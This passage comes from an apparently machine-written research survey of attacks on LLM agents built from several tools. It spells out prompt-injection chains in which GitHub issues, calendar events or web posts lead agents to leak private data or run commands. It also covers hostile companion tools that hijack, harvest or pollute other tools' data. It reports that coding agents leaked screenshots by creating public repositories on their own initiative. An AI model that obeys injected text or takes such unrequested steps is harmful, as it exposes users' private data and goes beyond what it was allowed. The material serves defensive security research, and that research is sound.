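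The last three rules keep the search manageable, but each can exclude a real attack. The fourth rule excludes an attack that has to write two files with the same tool, and the sixth excludes a chain of five tools. The fifth should exclude any chain in which the earlier calls only make the last one possible, but 3 per cent of the chain reports in the full collection are labelled as this type, perhaps because SCAN-MCP labels the finished reports in a separate step.

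The model rules out most possible chains by rejecting links between tools. Across a sample of 100 servers, Zha and colleagues recorded 9,871 decisions about pairs of tools, of which 7,785 (78.87 per cent) were rejections. Nine tools would form 3,600 chains of two to four tools if all the links existed, but about 66 if the model accepted 21 per cent of the links and they were spread evenly.

The researchers reviewed all the accepted links in the sample and found 98.39 per cent correct. They did not measure how many of the rejected links were real, so the figure does not show how often SCAN-MCP misses a link.

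SCAN-MCP examines only pairs of tools on the same server. Zha and colleagues explain that including pairs on different servers would make the analysis harder to scale and reproduce, because those tools can share files, web requests, prompts or login details outside the protocol. This restriction excludes many pairs when an agent connects to several servers. With three servers of nine tools each, for example, 486 of the 702 ordered pairs join tools on different servers.

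### Candidates, reports and confirmed findings

Zha and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Candidate | The flow or chain passes the fixed rules |
| Reported finding | A model has also written a sequence of calls with specific inputs and predicted a visible effect, such as a new file |
| Confirmed finding | An analyst has made those calls in an isolated virtual machine and observed the predicted effect |

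The 27,123 findings in 10,121 servers, which include flaws in single tools as well as chains, are at the middle level. A model predicted an effect in each case, but nobody ran most of them. The researchers tested all 150 reports from the 100-server sample and confirmed 124, a precision of 82.67 per cent. They counted a report as unconfirmed if they couldn't run it, for example because it needed a login they didn't have, so some of the other 26 may be real.

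They also removed parts of SCAN-MCP and repeated the analysis of the same servers:

| Version | Reports | Confirmed | Precision | Confirmed chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 150 | 124 | 82.67% | 19 |
| Without filters | 519 | 168 | 32.37% | 27 |
| Without slicing | 215 | 46 | 21.40% | 0 |
| Without links between tools | 130 | 105 | 80.77% | 0 |
| Model alone, reading the whole project | 126 | 64 | 50.79% | 6 |

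The filters check that each source and sink has supporting code and matches a known dangerous operation. They removed 369 reports, but 44 of those described real flaws, including eight chains. The complete version therefore missed at least eight of the 27 chains that analysts could confirm. Whether the filters are worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to test a report, because without them an analyst would test more than eight additional reports for each additional real flaw.

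The model working alone also found 44 real flaws in single tools that SCAN-MCP missed, although SCAN-MCP found all six chains that the model found alone. Both versions used Grok 4 Fast as their main model, which is well behind current models. A newer one might find more chains on its own and need the filters less.

The sample provides little evidence about large servers. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 30.9 per cent of the chain reports in the full collection, but none of the 20 reports that the researchers tested.

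### Tracing data from skill to skill

The scanner built by Gandhi and colleagues looks for links between skills. Unlike SCAN-MCP, it applies fixed rules first and uses a model later. It links two skills if one writes a file that the other reads, sets an environment variable that the other reads, or invokes the other by name. An environment variable is a named value that programs on a computer can share.

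A shared file does no harm if the second skill only displays it. The scanner therefore traces what the second skill does with the file's contents and records whether they become program code, part of a command, instructions for the agent, or the address of a web request.

Some skills affect each other without sharing a file or variable. The scanner links these using rules about what skills return and what they act on. One rule links a skill that lists targets, such as files or accounts, to a skill that changes the targets it receives. Another links a skill that issues a verdict to a skill that acts on a verdict from elsewhere. A language model then reads the skills together and proposes links that only their instructions reveal.

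Seven further rules search the resulting graph for dangerous patterns, such as a path of up to six links from a skill that reads sensitive data to one that sends data out. A model compares each match with the original files and must quote evidence for every link. Ordinary code discards any quotation that does not appear in the files, so the model cannot rely on invented evidence, though it can still misread real evidence.

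### Testing the scanner on SCR-Bench

To measure accuracy, Gandhi and colleagues needed combinations of skills whose effects were already known, so they adapted SCR-Bench, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues that runs agents in simulated environments and records whether a harmful change occurs. Its three parts test different ways one skill can influence another. The rates below are averages across five to ten models.

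| Part | What it tests | Harm in the comparison run | Harm in the combined run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | Whether an agent finds a target with one skill and acts on it with another | 1.4% | 33.6% |
| Trust transfer | Whether an endorsement from one skill leads the agent to install a harmful one | 1.1% | 83.9% |
| Authorisation confusion | Whether the agent treats advice as approval | 15.7% | 34.0% |

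The capability-flow test counts a run as harmful only if the second skill acts on the target that the first skill found. In the comparison runs, the agent has only the second skill. With both skills, the share of harmful runs ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.

The authorisation results are weaker evidence about combinations of skills. The approval rate was already 27.0 per cent when the agent received a related task description and nothing from another skill. In a subset of 52 cases, plain findings from another skill raised the rate only from 14.6 to 18.4 per cent, while the task description alone raised it to 35.1 per cent. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from context that makes a request look ordinary, whether or not that context comes from another skill.

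Gandhi and colleagues turned these cases into a test for scanners, with 668 risky sets of skills and 657 harmless ones. Most of the harmless sets were control versions of the risky cases. The scanners they compared included SkillsGuard, an existing tool that can use a model to rate a set of skills as a whole.

| Method | Risky sets found | Harmless sets flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
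| Scanner of Gandhi and colleagues | 665 | 9 | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| SkillsGuard, in its best configuration | 663 | 214 | 75.6% | 99.3% |
| Model reading each set without a graph | 657 | 362 | 64.5% | 98.4% |

All three methods found nearly every risky set. The new scanner's advantage is that it recognises harmless sets, whereas the model without a graph flagged more than half of them.

A second test measured what each stage contributes, using 485 sets from the capability-flow and authorisation parts. Of these, 267 were risky, and the fixed rules alone found 146 of them (54.7 per cent) with no false alarms. The rules found none of the authorisation cases, so all 146 must have come from the 150 capability-flow cases. The difference is plausible because code often shows that a skill returns a list of targets, while advice that an agent mistakes for approval is usually ordinary prose.

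With the model's links added, the scanner found 99.2 per cent of the risky sets but also flagged 7.0 per cent of the harmless ones. The final check against the files lowered these figures to 95.4 and 2.4 per cent. The fixed rules added almost nothing once the model was in use, since the scanner found 98.9 per cent of the risky sets without them.

These averages over five runs do not fit the main result well. They imply that the complete scanner missed about 12 of the 267 risky sets, but in the main test it missed only three of all 668, which included the same 267. Gandhi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

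About half the sets in the benchmark are risky, but dangerous combinations are probably much rarer among public skills. The researchers also scanned 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, which form about 1.26 million pairs. If a scanner wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand, it would raise more than 1,200 false alarms.

### Two composite vulnerabilities in public skills

The scanner found two composite vulnerabilities in the public collection, and Gandhi and colleagues reproduced them in a sandbox. They do not report how many other results their analysts rejected, so the scanner's precision on real combinations is unknown.

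The first vulnerability involves one skill that searches records of an agent's past sessions and another that posts messages to Slack. An attacker hides an instruction in a GitHub issue. An agent reads the issue during an ordinary task, and the text stays in the session record. When the first skill later retrieves that record, the instruction can lead the agent to send an unauthorised Slack message. The model proposed the link between the two skills, which the fixed rules had missed because the skills share no file or variable and neither invokes the other.

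In the second vulnerability, a feed monitor brings an attacker's address into the conversation and a diagnostic skill sends a stored access token to that address. Both skills come from the same repository, so separate authorship does not explain why nobody noticed the combination.

The researchers ran each attack 12 times with each of two models, after giving the agents advance approval for shell commands:

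| Attack | GPT-5.2-Codex | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in the session history | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Token sent to the attacker's address | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

In the other ten runs of the first attack, GPT-5.2-Codex recognised the hidden instruction and reported it to the user. The static analysis showed that a path existed, but the researchers had to run the agents to learn how often each model would follow it.

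### When capabilities alone decide

SkillReact, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses a much simpler analysis. It flags a pair of skills if their combined capabilities match a forbidden pattern, whether or not data can pass between them.

After removing skills that matched a pattern on their own, the researchers had 651 skills, which form 211,575 pairs. SkillReact flagged 47,075 of these pairs (22.25 per cent). In 71.6 per cent of the flagged pairs, the combined capabilities included reading files and sending data over the network, both of which are common in useful software. SkillReact detects capabilities by matching text patterns in descriptions as well as code, so a note that a skill needs no access key can count as evidence that it uses one.

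These weaknesses help explain why the researchers judged only about 18 per cent of the matches to be real risks. Even that estimate is weakly supported, because a match counted as real if both capabilities existed and the risk was plausible, with no need to demonstrate an attack. The human reviewer also saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding, and agreed with the models in all 159 cases where they agreed with each other.

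A separate part of SkillReact explicitly asks a model to download and run a program, and records which commands the model issues. In nine trials each, Claude Haiku 4.5 always issued both commands, Claude Opus 4.7 usually issued only the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Given the control runs without any skills, these trials measure the model's willingness to comply, not the danger of the pair of skills.

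A more selective analysis can avoid many of the false alarms. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, present KnotScryer, which links two skills only under four conditions:

- The first skill's output is of a type that the second can use.
- The agent can see that output.
- The agent can supply the second skill's input.
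- The skills' files contain evidence for the second and third conditions.

The second condition rules out a link from a skill that writes its results to a private log. The third condition rules out a link to a skill that needs a login token the agent doesn't have. Among 1,062 popular skills, KnotScryer found 13 candidate chains. It found 126 without the second condition and 103 without the third. When Li, Fu and colleagues ran attacks on these larger sets, only 40.0 per cent succeeded on the set of 126 and 33.2 per cent on the set of 103.

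KnotScryer found 612 chains in the full collection of 13,598 skills, all of which had passed their marketplace's security review. The researchers tested every chain on three agent programs with three models each. On average, 79.2 per cent worked in at least one of two attempts. These results are much stronger evidence than a plausible match. However, the success rate depends on the attacker being well prepared. In the attack the paper describes in most detail, the attacker knows which skills the victim has installed and names one of them in a hostile email.

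Li, Fu and colleagues did not test whether the last skill would do the same harm if it received the attacker's data directly, so their 612 chains may include many that only deliver hostile content to a skill that is dangerous on its own. KnotScryer also leaves out links through shared file paths and environment variables, so it would miss a chain in which only a saved script connects two skills. The scanner of Gandhi and colleagues could link those skills through the file.

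### Static analysis and fuzzing compared

SCAN-MCP and ChainFuzzer illustrate the main trade-off between static analysis and fuzzing:

| | SCAN-MCP | ChainFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools examined | 90,200 on 10,121 servers | 998 in 20 applications |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 27,123 | 365 |
| Evidence for each report | A model's prediction of the effect | A run of the agent that satisfied an oracle |

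Static analysis is faster partly because its findings still have to be confirmed separately. At the speeds Zha and colleagues measured, SCAN-MCP would need about eight minutes to match 50 tools to their code and 18 minutes to judge the 2,450 tool pairs, before analysing any chains. ChainFuzzer took an average of 3.4 hours for an application of about that size, but this included running the attacks.

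A static analyser can also examine code that no test executes. It may still miss connections that depend on details set only at run time. For instance, if a skill computes a file's name while it runs, the fixed rules of Gandhi and colleagues cannot match that file to another skill. Their data-flow analysis also covers only Python, JavaScript and shell scripts.

A fuzzer avoids these problems when it triggers the right run, but its failure to reproduce a statically predicted chain is not enough reason to dismiss the chain. Research on ordinary call graphs has the same difficulty. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (2026) compares graphs from static analysis with graphs of the calls that programs made during test runs. It treats the test-run graphs as a lower bound, because a call that never occurred in a test may still be possible.

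Nobody has measured what share of the dangerous chains in public software either method finds, since that would require a complete list of them. The high recall on SCR-Bench applies only to cases that other researchers had constructed.

The false alarm rate depends more on how thoroughly an analyser checks each link than on whether it runs the code. About 17 per cent of SCAN-MCP's reports remained unconfirmed, while about 82 per cent of SkillReact's matches were not real risks. Fuzzers tend to raise fewer false alarms because an oracle has to detect an effect before they report a vulnerability. AgentFuzz, which targets one sink at a time, raised none in its main test. A loose oracle, such as ChainFuzzer's for command injection, weakens this advantage.

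Static analysis can predict a chain, but someone has to run the chain to prove it is exploitable. Zha and colleagues confirmed their chains without a model, so they did not show that an agent would choose those calls. In a successful ChainFuzzer run, an agent does make the calls in the chain, but its prompt spells out each step.

The two methods work well together, and Wu and colleagues use the first to guide the second in ChainFuzzer. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to privacy. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to email a payment date to an auditor, and the agent sends the whole record, including the card number.

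AgentRaft first maps the agent's tools by linking those whose output and input types are compatible, and a model removes links that make no sense. It then writes prompts to make the agent follow the remaining paths, and tracks which data the agent sends out. A group of models votes on whether the agent sent more than the task required. In tests on agents that the researchers had set up themselves, 150 of these prompts covered 98.68 per cent of the known leaking chains, while 300 prompts written without the map covered less than 20 per cent. AgentRaft still had to run the agent, because the code could not show which parts of a record the model would include in an email, for example.

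## Hostile tools that insert themselves into a chain

Most of the fuzzers and code analysers described so far look for dangerous chains among benign tools. The developer of a malicious tool can create such a chain deliberately, by describing the tool so that the agent chooses to run it just before or just after a popular one. The malicious tool can then copy or change the popular tool's input or output. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls these two attacks cross-tool harvesting and cross-tool polluting.

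### Taking over the order of execution

An agent's control flow is the order in which its tools run during a task. The model sets this order largely based on the tools' descriptions, which the tools' developers write.

Li, Cui and colleagues write the choice as T = select(S, D). Here S is the conversation so far, D is the set of descriptions of all available tools, and T is the set of tools the model picks. The tools' code does not appear in the formula. Let T* be the honest tools that the model would most probably choose. A hostile tool t then has to meet two conditions:

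- Pr(T* ∪ {t} | S) ≥ Pr(T* | S) + ε, for some ε > 0. The model must be more likely to choose the honest tools together with t than to choose them alone.
- exec(T, S) ≈ exec(T ∪ {t}, S). Running t as well must leave the result close in meaning to what the honest tools would have produced.

The second condition keeps the attack inconspicuous. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tests an attack that does not meet it, in which a malicious tool replaces an honest tool of the same name before the session begins. All three models called the malicious tool every time and leaked data to it, but the agents completed only 17 per cent of their tasks because the tool disrupted the work at the first step. Users would probably notice so many failures. Polluting meets the second condition only loosely, since it deliberately changes the result, but the changed result still looks like an answer to the request.

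A hostile tool can get an agent to call it by offering something that a popular tool needs. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, has a YouTube search tool that takes a single piece of text containing the search words, a comma and the maximum number of results. A hostile tool can claim to put requests into this format. Agents with both tools call the hostile one first, and it returns correctly formatted text. It also sends the request to the attacker's server, which can replace the search words if they concern a subject the attacker has chosen, such as an election candidate. The search tool then finds the videos that the attacker wants the user to see.

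A hostile tool can also offer information that another tool needs. For example, a financial news tool needs a company's stock market symbol, so a hostile tool can offer to look it up. GPT-4o-mini could supply the symbol and use the news tool correctly without help, but it still called the hostile tool when one was available. Other hostile tools can offer to explain errors or check common formats such as web addresses, which lets an attacker target many tools at once.

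A hostile tool may not need to run to do harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which instructions hidden in a tool's description told the agent to read private files, and adds that a malicious server can alter how an agent uses a trusted email server in the same way. The malicious tool needs no access to files or email, because the model calls trusted tools that have it. A trace of such an attack could therefore contain only calls to trusted tools.

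### Harvesting and polluting

In the frameworks that Li, Cui and colleagues studied, one tool cannot directly read another's results. It receives only the arguments that the model writes. A hostile tool therefore collects data by declaring a parameter for it, with a plausible reason. In one example, a tool is presented as a way to check a location before the agent searches for the nearest airport, and it takes the user's current address as a parameter, supposedly for comparison. If the address is already in the conversation, the model supplies it. The tool can then send it to a remote server, as many legitimate tools do with their arguments.

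How polluting works depends on the hostile tool's position. A tool that runs first can change the other tool's input, as in the YouTube example. In one test run, the task was to get Netflix's stock price, but the hostile tool supplied the symbol for Nike, an error that could lead a trading agent to place the wrong order. A tool that runs second can change the output. One of the researchers' examples is presented as a tool for validating financial data, but it raises the stock prices by 10 per cent.

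### How Chord tests a tool

Chord, the scanner that Li, Cui and colleagues built, takes an honest tool as its target and attacks it in three phases:

1. **Hijacking.** A language model reads the target's name and description and writes two hostile companions, one to run before the target and one to run after it. Chord also generates requests that need the target, and runs a fresh agent on five of them for each companion. If the agent uses a companion as intended in fewer than three runs, Chord revises its description and tries again.
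2. **Harvesting.** Chord lists the kinds of data the target handles, such as a search query or the contents of a document. It gives the companion a parameter for each kind, and checks over five runs whether the agent fills it in.
3. **Polluting.** Chord gives the companion code that changes the target's input or output, and checks over another five runs whether the change takes effect.

The researchers collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, another agent framework. They tested the 66 that they could set up without paid accounts or complicated outside systems. A tool counted as vulnerable to an attack if the attack succeeded at least once in five runs, with the companion in either position:

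| Attack | Companion before the target | Companion after the target | Either position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 47 tools | 35 tools | 50 of 66 (75.8%) |
| Harvesting | 45 tools | 31 tools | 48 of 66 (72.7%) |
| Polluting | 35 tools | 25 tools | 45 of 66 (68.2%) |

The introduction to *Les Dissonances* gives the harvesting and polluting rates as shares of the hijacked tools, but the counts show that they are shares of all 66 tools. Of the 50 hijacked tools, 96 per cent were also vulnerable to harvesting and 90 per cent to polluting.

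One success in five runs is a generous threshold for counting a tool as vulnerable. An attack that worked in 10 per cent of runs would still succeed at least once in ten runs, five in each position, about 65 per cent of the time. This matters little for hijacking, because the typical hijacked tool had a success rate of 100 per cent with the companion in the first position. Polluting was less reliable. The researchers report that half of the vulnerable tools gave false results in at least two of five runs, so up to half may have counted because of a single run.

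The hijacking rate also needs careful reading because Chord does not compare its hostile tools with a harmless companion that offers the same help. An agent would presumably call that companion too. The rate therefore mostly measures how readily an agent accepts an offer of help, and developers often want their agents to accept such offers. The harvesting and polluting results are better evidence of harm.

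The test agents used GPT-4o. When the researchers reran the LangChain attacks with other models, a companion tool placed first succeeded in 75.2 per cent of runs with GPT-4o, 57.9 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B and 25.9 per cent with Llama 4 Scout. They suggest that models with stronger reasoning are more exposed because they are better at working out how the two tools fit together. But Llama 4 Scout often produced invalid tool calls, which partly explains its low rate, and three models are too few to predict how current ones would behave. The existing protections the researchers tried made no consistent difference to the attacks.

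### Why testing the target alone is not enough

Testing the YouTube search tool by itself cannot reveal that it is exposed, because it would correctly return matching videos even if the tester used the attacker's search words. The fault lies in the difference between what the user asked for and what the tool received, and the tool does not receive the user's request. Testing the target reveals even less about harvesting, because the model copies the stolen data from the conversation into the hostile tool's arguments, so the data does not leave through the target's code.

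The search tool's unusual input format makes it a target, but the format is not a bug. Chord's figure of 75 per cent therefore describes combinations of a target, a companion and a model, rather than the share of tools with a flaw that their developers could find and fix.

Testing the hostile tool alone is more promising, but this can also fail. The YouTube companion returns a correct list for every subject except the few that interest the attacker. Li, Cui and colleagues point out that the attacker can keep the code that makes the changes on a remote server, where someone reviewing the tool's package cannot read it. Even the tool's description can come from that server when the agent starts.

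Not all of these attacks meet the strict definition of a multi-tool vulnerability. If a hostile companion runs after a document search and sends out what the search found, the leak needs both tools, because the search supplies the data. If the companion runs first and takes the user's query, no other tool has to run. The target matters only because its presence in the list gave the model a reason to call the companion. Chord found harvesting by a companion that ran after the target for 31 of the 66 tools, so 31 is closer than 48 to the number of true multi-tool leaks, though some of those 31 may have leaked only the query.

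### Chains that start from outside content

An attacker can also steer an agent through a chain of legitimate tools without installing anything. *Mind Your Server* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies three-step chains in which the agent reads outside content containing an attacker's instructions, reads private data, and then sends that data out. In the paper's example, a user asks for recent posts on a subject, and one of the posts leads the agent to read a configuration file containing access keys and email it to the attacker. This is indirect prompt injection using several tools that each supply an ability the others lack.

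To find out how common the necessary tools are, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools. A language model read the tools' descriptions and marked those that seemed able to perform one of the three steps. After reviewers had checked the labels, 5,666 tools remained. The researchers then had an agent run these tools, and confirmed the ability in 1,062 of them (8.7 per cent):

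| Step | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside content | 487 | 128 |
| Reading private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sending data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of the three | 1,062 | 370 |

The true number is probably higher, because about 30 per cent of the servers needed accounts with outside services that were hard to obtain, and others did not run reliably. But the ability to fetch a web page or send an email is not a flaw, so the census counts possible parts of an attack rather than vulnerabilities.

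Although 27.2 per cent of the servers had at least one such tool, only two servers could supply all three steps. Most complete chains therefore need tools from several servers, and SCAN-MCP would miss those chains because it compares only tools on the same server. If someone installed servers from the collection at random, the chance of having all three abilities would be about 5 per cent with five servers and 21 per cent with ten. Real users may need fewer servers, since many agents can already read files and fetch web pages.

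Zhao and colleagues also built ten chains from popular tools and ran each one ten times in the coding program Cursor, which was set to approve tool calls automatically. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and the attacks succeeded in 36 per cent of the 100 runs. The chain that never leaked data combined tools for reading web pages, looking up work plans and naming folders in a music collection. The researchers conclude that an attack is more likely to succeed when its tools have related functions.

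The choice of model mattered more. On a chain that fetched a page, read a file and sent an email, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 75 attempts each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in 53 of 75. The attacks used three fixed wordings, so an attacker who adapted the text might succeed more often. These results also don't show that the same models would resist the hostile companions that Chord generates. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, a web page contains instructions unrelated to the user's request, whereas a companion offers help with the request itself, so a model that has learned to ignore stray instructions may still accept it.

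### Is a hostile tool likely to be installed?

Chord's results matter only if people add hostile tools to their agents. Zhao and colleagues call this assumption "overly restrictive" because the user has to install or trust an unverified server. Li, Cui and colleagues reply that developers often import tools in bundles, which can hide a hostile one, and that some repositories publish tools without checking them. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the security company OX looked at 15,465 listed MCP servers and found no vetting by the marketplaces.

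Recent incidents also support the assumption. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (2026) describes attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords and keys. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports on two servers advertised as tools for checking users' points on cryptocurrency exchanges, which installed malware instead. The attackers' wallets had received about $49,900 since February.

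These cases show that people install hostile packages, but they don't show that attackers need chains. The fake servers installed their malware as soon as they were started, before the agent had called any tool. An attacker whose code runs freely on the user's computer can often take files and keys directly. Harvesting and polluting are more useful to an attacker whose tool runs in a sandbox or on a remote server, where the agent's conversation may be the only way to reach the user's email or another company's data.

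In those settings, each additional server gives a hostile server more to exploit. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports that attacks in its tests succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time when the hostile server was the agent's only server and 78.3 per cent when it was one of five.

A tool may also be harmless when the user installs it and turn hostile later. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the official MCP registry, where 8,900 servers had published more than one version. Of these, 40.6 per cent had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier, and 4.2 per cent had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these changes may be routine, such as a reworded summary. But the registry does not record the descriptions of individual tools, so a developer could rewrite one to make the model more likely to choose that tool, and the registry would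 not show the change.

Fixing a server at one version may not prevent such changes. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports tests by the security company Corelight in which servers fixed at one version still silently downloaded new versions of the software they depend on. Behaviour can also change within a session. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) tested six agents with servers that return correct answers until the agent relies on them and then turn hostile, and found the agents substantially susceptible. A tester who examined such a server before installation, or only during its first few calls, would have seen only correct answers.

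## Chains found in deployed products

Researchers have also found dangerous chains in popular products where none of the tools is malicious. They built the attacks in the four cases below as demonstrations, and none of the researchers reports that anyone had used the chain to do real harm.

| Chain | How researchers found it | Link the vendor changed | CVE records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public issue, private repository, public pull request | Automated analyser | The last, for passwords and keys only | None |
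| Git server and filesystem server | Reading the code | The first | Three, all for the Git server |
| Calendar event and command tool | By hand | None | None |
| Opening a page, clicking, uploading a file | Automated analyser, then a manual test | The last | None reported |

### Private code in a public pull request

GitHub stores code in repositories. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue, and a developer proposes a change by opening a pull request. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user who has public and private repositories and has connected an agent to them through GitHub's official MCP server:

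1. The attacker opens an issue in the public repository that contains instructions for the agent.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues, and the agent reads the attacker's text.
3. The agent reads the user's private repositories.
4. The agent puts what it found into a pull request in the public repository, where anyone can read it.

In the demonstration, Claude 4 Opus published the test user's salary and a plan to move to South America, though every tool worked as intended. The pull request tool will publish any text, but an attacker who doesn't know the salary can't supply it, so the leak requires both reading private data and writing publicly. By that reasoning the chain meets the strict definition, although Invariant Labs reports no control test with the pull request tool alone. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, but many users switch to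 "Always Allow".

Invariant Labs found the chain with an analyser it was developing as a product. It described the problem as architectural and said GitHub could not solve it by patching the server. Arora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, found no response from GitHub, and notes that a user's later report of the same problem went stale without an official reply. GitHub changed the server in August 2025. According to GitHub (2025), the server now blocks calls that would put a detected secret into a public repository, unless the user overrides the block. This protects passwords and access keys, but it would probably not have stopped the demonstration, because the leaked salary doesn't look like a credential.

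A similar chain appeared in July 2026 in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product that runs agents inside GitHub. Levi's *GitLost* shows that an outsider could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) adds that the agents had read access across the organisation and posted the data as public comments, and that nobody has confirmed a real attack. GitHub supplied both the product that ran the agent and the repositories it read, so it had more control over the chain than in the first case.

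### A Git server and a filesystem server

Git records successive versions of the files in a folder. Anthropic publishes an official MCP server that lets agents use Git, and a setting specifies which repository the server should work in. A researcher at the security company Cyata read the server's code to learn how it worked, and noticed that the server never checked the agent's requests against this setting. The tool for creating new repositories also accepted any folder.

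Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* explains how the team turned this into an attack. The agent reads hostile text that leads it to create a repository in a folder it can write to. It then uses a second official server, which handles files, to save a script and a Git configuration that names the script as a command. When the agent uses Git to add a file to the repository, Git runs the script.

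Git runs such commands by design, and the filesystem server is meant to save files. The Git server was at fault because it ignored the limit the user had set. The chain still requires both servers, unless the filesystem server can write to a folder whose contents the computer runs automatically.

Cyata first reported the unchecked paths, and a way to read private files through them, on 24 June 2025. The next day the report was marked "informative", meaning that it did not call for a fix. Cyata then looked for a more serious consequence, and on 6 July it sent a second report containing the chain and a separate flaw that let a single call overwrite any file. Anthropic reopened the case, accepted it in September and committed a fix on 17 December. It is unclear which of the two findings in the second report changed the decision.

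Coinlive reports that Anthropic removed the tool for creating repositories and tightened the path checks. The fix therefore blocks the first step in the chain but does not change the filesystem server. Cyata still advises users to check which servers they run together.

### From a calendar event to a command

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack that starts when a user asks Claude to check the latest calendar events and take care of them. One event contains an attacker's request to download and run a program. The calendar connector returns the event, and Claude passes the request to a tool that runs commands on the user's computer. The researchers looked for the plainest wording that would work and didn't need to disguise the request.

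Anthropic declined to change anything. It told Infosecurity Magazine that the victim must have installed the tools on purpose and allowed them to run without prompts (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). LayerX emphasises that the user sees no confirmation prompt. The two accounts are compatible, since a standing permission removes the prompt.

This case fails the strict test for a multi-tool vulnerability because the calendar only delivers the text, as the web search did for the unrestricted command tool. Users are in just as much danger, but a tester could find the dangerous part by examining the command tool alone.

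### Navigate, click, upload

The weak point is less obvious in the browser chain of Zha and colleagues, in which an agent opens an attacker's page, clicks its file button and uploads a private file. The first two calls affect only the browser. The upload tool does what any website's file button does, except that the agent, not a person, picks the file. The upload tool can't cause this leak from a clean state, because there is no open file request and no attacker's page to receive the file. SCAN-MCP proposed the chain, and an analyst confirmed it in a sandbox.

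Zha and colleagues reported the chain to the vendor, which first replied that it fell outside the project's declared security scope. About two weeks later, the vendor fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handles file paths. The researchers take the patch as independent evidence that flaws between tools matter in practice. The patch shows that the vendor came to consider the behaviour worth changing. But it changed only one tool, so the vendor may have considered the problem an ordinary path flaw and never accepted the argument about chains.

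The paper doesn't name the vendor. Microsoft added a restriction of this kind to its Playwright MCP server, which also controls browsers, though this may not be the same patch. According to NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55*, uploads may come only from the user's project folders unless the operator turns the limit off. Such a limit protects the system's password file, but an agent could still upload an access key that a developer keeps in the project folder.

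### A leak without an attacker

The largest known leak of this kind had no attacker. Developers often ask a coding agent to make a change and show them before-and-after screenshots. GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but not images. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, describes how agents got round this by creating a new public repository, uploading the screenshots there and linking to them from the private pull request.

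The security company Glow found that AI coding agents had leaked more than 13,000 internal images, including billing records, from over 300 organisations to public GitHub repositories (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). Developers had asked for the screenshots and were entitled to create repositories, and a link in a pull request is harmless. The leak came from the order in which the agents combined these steps.

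This case had no attacker, so it is not a multi-tool vulnerability as defined here, and it involved no hostile data for a fuzzer to insert. It also complicates the idea that an agent with fewer tools is safer, since the agents built the chain to make up for not having a tool for attaching an image.

Companies were unlikely to notice these cases. Heaton reports that 93 per cent were in repositories under an employee's personal username, which checks of the company's own account do not cover. Scanners for leaked passwords also miss those shown in pictures, because they check only text.

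### Who is responsible for a chain

In most of these cases, each tool's maintainer can say that the tool works as designed. Responsibility then falls on whoever combined the tools, but several parties contributed. The user installed them, the agent's developer wrote the software that merges them into one list, and the model chose the order of the calls.

In its reply to LayerX, Anthropic placed the responsibility on the user, who chooses the servers and grants the permissions. This is partly fair, because the maker of a calendar connector cannot know that a customer also has a tool that runs commands. However, permission to use a tool usually applies wherever the tool's input comes from. Users who let the agent run commands without asking for approval may be thinking of their own requests, and may not have considered that the agent could treat a stranger's calendar text as a request.

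Invariant Labs argues that the fix has to be made at the level of the agent system. The agent software receives every tool's result and passes every argument to the next tool, so only it could observe the whole chain. Deciding which data flows to block is difficult. LayerX says calendar data should never reach a command tool without the user's consent. That is reasonable for calendars, but a similar rule for bug reports would interrupt programming agents, which routinely read reports from strangers and then run code to fix the bugs.

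Model Context Protocol's rules list intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities. According to one entry, a malicious server on the user's machine can already run any code because the user started it. This makes users responsible for avoiding malicious servers, but gives them no guidance on non-malicious servers that are dangerous when used together.

Roy Paz of LayerX told Infosecurity Magazine that the industry needs a "shared responsibility" model that assigns each layer of security to someone. Until one exists, fixes seem to depend on whether one tool in the chain can be restricted further and still be useful, though this pattern is tentative because there are so few cases. The Git server can be limited to one repository, and an upload tool can be limited to a project folder. A command tool has to run commands to be useful, and nobody changed the one in the calendar chain.

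### How CVE records handle chains

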